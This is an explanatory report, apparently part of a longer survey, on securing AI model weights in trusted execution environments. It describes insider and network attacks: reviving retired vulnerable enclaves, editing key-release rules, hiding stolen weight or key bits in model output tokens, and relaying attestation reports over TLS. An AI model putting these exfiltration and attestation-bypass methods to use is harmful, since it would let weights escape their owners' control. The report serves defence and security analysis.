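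A reproducible build does not reveal a leak that is already in the source code, or a fault that reaches every builder, such as a sabotaged compiler. The paper cites a 2016 conference talk showing that, in one set-up, the build tools for SGX enclaves were available only over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. The image also contains a lot of code that the owner did not write, such as Linux and PyTorch, and an insider may find an exploitable bug there without planting one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the loader needs.

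### Approving a new measurement

A changed loader gets no key until someone adds its new measurement to the approved list. An owner can require several people to approve each addition. Suppose ten employees can approve measurements and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt. If one approval is enough, the chance that at least one employee could release a bad loader alone is 9.6%. If two are required, the chance that the group contains at least two corrupt employees is about 0.4%. The real gain is probably smaller, because one attacker may recruit several colleagues, and an honest reviewer may approve a change without understanding it. The paper calls for audits but does not set a number of approvers.

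The owner also has to remove old measurements from the list. A retired loader with a known bug still attests correctly, so an attacker can start it, exploit the bug and obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. An insider could help by leaving an old entry in place, which attracts less attention than adding a new one.

A public log of approved measurements would be a further control, though the paper does not propose one. The owner would publish each measurement in a list that it can extend but not rewrite, and the key broker would reject any measurement not on the list. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publicly logs every production build of Private Cloud Compute, its service that runs AI models for Apple devices.

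Such a log prevents secret releases but not bad ones. Each entry is only a hash, so outsiders cannot judge the software unless they also have the image or the source code. They may also notice a problem too late, because an insider could take the key within minutes of approval. The broker could wait 48 hours after publication before accepting a new measurement, but this would also delay urgent security fixes.

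### Altering the key-release rules

An insider who can edit the rules for releasing the key can get the key without changing the loader. The key is stored in a key management system (KMS), and the paper compares three places to run the KMS.

| Location of the KMS | Advantage | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own service | It may already support attestation | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account, can edit the rules |
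| A server belonging to the model owner | The cloud company cannot edit the rules | The owner has to secure the server and its connection, and check attestation reports correctly |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the TEE | It is hard to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

The paper illustrates the first danger with an owner who uses Amazon's cloud. An attacker takes over the owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and identifies the key that protects them. The attacker can then decrypt the weights outside any TEE by making one edit to the rules.

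Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that running the KMS on the owner's server eliminates the risk of someone editing its rules. This is true for an attacker who has only the cloud account, but the owner's administrators could still change the rules. A KMS inside the TEE gives better protection against them if its rules are part of the measured code, because editing a rule then requires a new release. Someone still has to approve each new version that inherits the key.

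The paper also advises owners to log every use of the KMS, which helps to trace a theft afterwards. For especially dangerous models, it advises keeping the KMS offline except when the service needs to decrypt the weights, so that an insider has less time to act.

### Exporting weights through the model's answers

The loader has to send answers out, and an insider could send the weights out by the same route. The design allows the loader to communicate only through a defined tunnel to the host, and the owner can limit which outside services the loader contacts. Auditors should also check that the loader uses the weights only for inference. These measures make it harder to open a new route, but the route for answers has to stay open.

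Limiting the volume of output offers some protection. If an altered loader hid one stolen bit in each token and the service produced 10,000 tokens per second, copying 140 GB of weights would take about three and a half years. But the key is again the easier target, because its 256 bits would fit in a single 256-token answer. The code that handles the key therefore needs the strictest review, and it should erase the key after use.

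Protecting users' data makes this kind of theft harder to detect. In a confidential-data service with end-to-end encryption, only the user and the TEE can read the answers, so nobody else can inspect them for hidden information. The insider could receive the answers by posing as an ordinary user.

### NVIDIA's division of trust

NVIDIA's reference design limits insiders by dividing the work among organisations. A separate key-release authority keeps the known-good measurements and the audit record and enforces the release rules, but it does not normally administer the hosts or virtual machines. An insider at the authority therefore has no machine to run an altered image on, and an insider at the platform operator cannot approve one.

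This separation does less to restrain the model provider's staff. The provider controls both the guest image and the key-release policy, so an employee with power over both could add leaking code to the image and authorise that image to receive the keys. NVIDIA states that its design does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider or a compromised key-release administrator.

The two designs also differ on whether the source code must be open to review. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say all parties must be able to audit the program in the TEE. NVIDIA considers it enough in practice for the parties to agree on signed software, measured builds, network paths and logging rules, but says high-assurance deployments may still require source review or evidence of a reproducible build. For very valuable weights, the stricter approach is easier to justify, because a signature and a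 measurement do not show what the code does.

### Attestation without identity

Even an honest release process fails if the key goes to the wrong computer. A key broker or user usually connects to a TEE with TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. In the opening handshake, the client and server agree on a shared secret, and the server presents a certificate that proves its name. Attested TLS adds an attestation report.

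*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two versions of attested TLS, including Intel's RA-TLS, that send the report instead of the certificate. The client can verify which software is running but not whose machine it is on. Usama and Peg (2026) point out that the measurement does not include the server's hostname, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different data centre.

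A diversion attack requires control of the network and an attestation key from any machine in the world, according to *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF. TEE.fail showed how to obtain such a key. Sakurai argues that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack, and that TEE Anchor's machine certificates prevent it.

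A relay attack uses a genuine report instead. Suppose a client sends the random number 583 and expects a report that contains it. An attacker forwards 583 to a genuine CVM, receives a signed report containing 583, and passes it to the client. The report is authentic and fresh, but the client has agreed on its shared secret with the attacker. Preventing this requires the report to include something that ties it to the client's own connection.

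### Seven binding methods and CVE-2026-33697

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analysed seven such binding methods with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. TLS derives its keys in stages, starting with the shared secret, then a key for the rest of the handshake, and finally a key for application data. An attestation report tied only to an early stage gives weaker protection.

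| What the report contains | Where it is in use | Latest stage it is tied to |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's Private Processing | None |
| Separate random number for attestation | No system named | None |
| Early exporter, a value that TLS derives during the handshake | No system named | Shared secret |
| Server's public key | No system named | None |
| Attestation number and early exporter | No system named | Shared secret |
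| Attestation number and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and an industry prototype | None |
| Attestation number, early exporter and public key | An earlier IETF draft | Shared secret |
| The researchers' own proposal | Not yet in use | Handshake key |

All seven methods were vulnerable to relay attacks, and even the researchers' proposal did not tie the report to the application key. Part of the difficulty is that the application key depends on a record of the handshake, and that record includes any report sent during the handshake. The report therefore cannot contain a value derived from the key.

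The official vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, on both SEV-SNP and TDX. The attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS private key through physical access, a side channel or a similar processor attack. This is realistic because StackWarp and TEE.fail both recovered private keys from CVMs, although a temporary key gives the attacker less time. No patch was available when the record appeared in March 2026.

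Sardar and colleagues also list Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp in TEEs, as vulnerable to the same flaw. Their timeline includes acknowledgements or advisories from the makers of Cocos AI, Contrast and Privasys, but none from Meta. The CVE record names only Cocos AI, although SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) mentions the CVE together with Meta's system, which could suggest that it was issued for Meta. In a version of the draft from late August, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) say they took no real data from any real system. They also warn readers not to assume that the named companies are less secure than others that use the same approach.

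The draft compares the CVE's severity score of 7.5 with Fabricked's 5.9 and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weak evidence, because scores depend heavily on how the assessor classifies the damage. The CVE record contains two ratings, high and medium, which differ in whether they treat the damage as extending beyond the vulnerable component.

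Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software and so has a commercial interest, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that only one way of tying attestation to a connection has failed. Its argument is sound for the release of model keys, because the KMS encrypts the weights' key with the public key in the attestation report. An attacker who relays the report would also have to steal the matching private key to recover the weights' key.

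### Repairs at the IETF

An IETF working group is writing a standard for attested TLS. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport*, calls for formal analysis while the standard is being written and forbids changing TLS's existing messages or how TLS derives keys.

Sardar and his colleagues want attestation to happen after the handshake, when both sides already have the application key. The IETF's *Application Layer Attestation* (2026) proposes this, using an existing method of authentication over an open TLS connection. *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation* (Reddy and Tschofenig, 2026) specifies how to carry the messages without changing TLS. In an April 2026 talk abstract, Sardar wrote that the repair was still undergoing formal analysis.

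A rival draft keeps attestation in the handshake and adds further checks afterwards. Sardar and colleagues object that the early attestation report adds complexity without adding security. In *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter*, a participant on the group's mailing list objects that the draft violates the charter by adding a message and extending the key derivation. In July 2026, the IETF was still collecting opinions in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) to build a consensus. In September, Privasys moved two of its products to post-handshake attestation without waiting for the standard.

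Another proposal, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), works with existing TLS libraries. Its system, TLSLatch, puts this value in the report:

b = H(server-role tag, group, Y), with Y = g^y

H is a hash function, the group identifies the mathematical setting, and Y is the public value that the server sends for this connection. The client computes the same hash from the Y it received, so it rejects a report made for another connection. A trusted observer in the CVM must also confirm that Y came from an active connection there. The secret number y must stay inside the CVM, because anyone who steals it can compute the shared secret.

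### RAND's recommendations

The top two security levels in RAND's 2024 report, SL4 and SL5, are for models with dangerous capabilities and attackers that range from leading cyber institutions to the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these two levels when it is available, and sets three conditions:

- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
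- The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the TEE and stay there.
- The owner must specify, audit and sign the code in advance, and the audit must confirm that the code does not leak the weights.

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP do not fully meet the first condition, because their manufacturers exclude attacks on the memory bus from scope. An external key broker does not meet the second condition, which is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that SL4 and SL5 effectively require a KMS inside the TEE. The third condition depends mainly on people and procedures. For SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts who search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights.

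At the highest levels, RAND's advice therefore relies on TEEs better than those an owner can simply buy, and on a trustworthy audit. RAND's later security guide lists SEV, TDX, SGX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as off-the-shelf options without repeating these conditions.

### Designs and running systems

Much of the published material describes what a company could build.

| System | Main purpose | Status |
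|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Protect users' data, model weights or both | Reference design |
| NVIDIA's architecture | Protect both on servers that customers operate | Blueprint with a list of industry partners |
| Cocos AI and Contrast | Run software and data in CVMs | Available software |
| Meta's Private Processing | Protect WhatsApp users' data | Service for WhatsApp |
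| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Protect Apple users' data | Service with logged production builds |

The two services are designed to protect users from the company that runs them, not to protect a developer's weights from its own staff. NVIDIA presents its architecture as a way to deploy frontier models and names partners such as Red Hat, Dell and HPE, but it does not name a customer running frontier weights on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not say that Anthropic's Claude models run under their design. AI developers have good reasons to keep such arrangements private, so a frontier model may still have been running in a TEE in late 2026.
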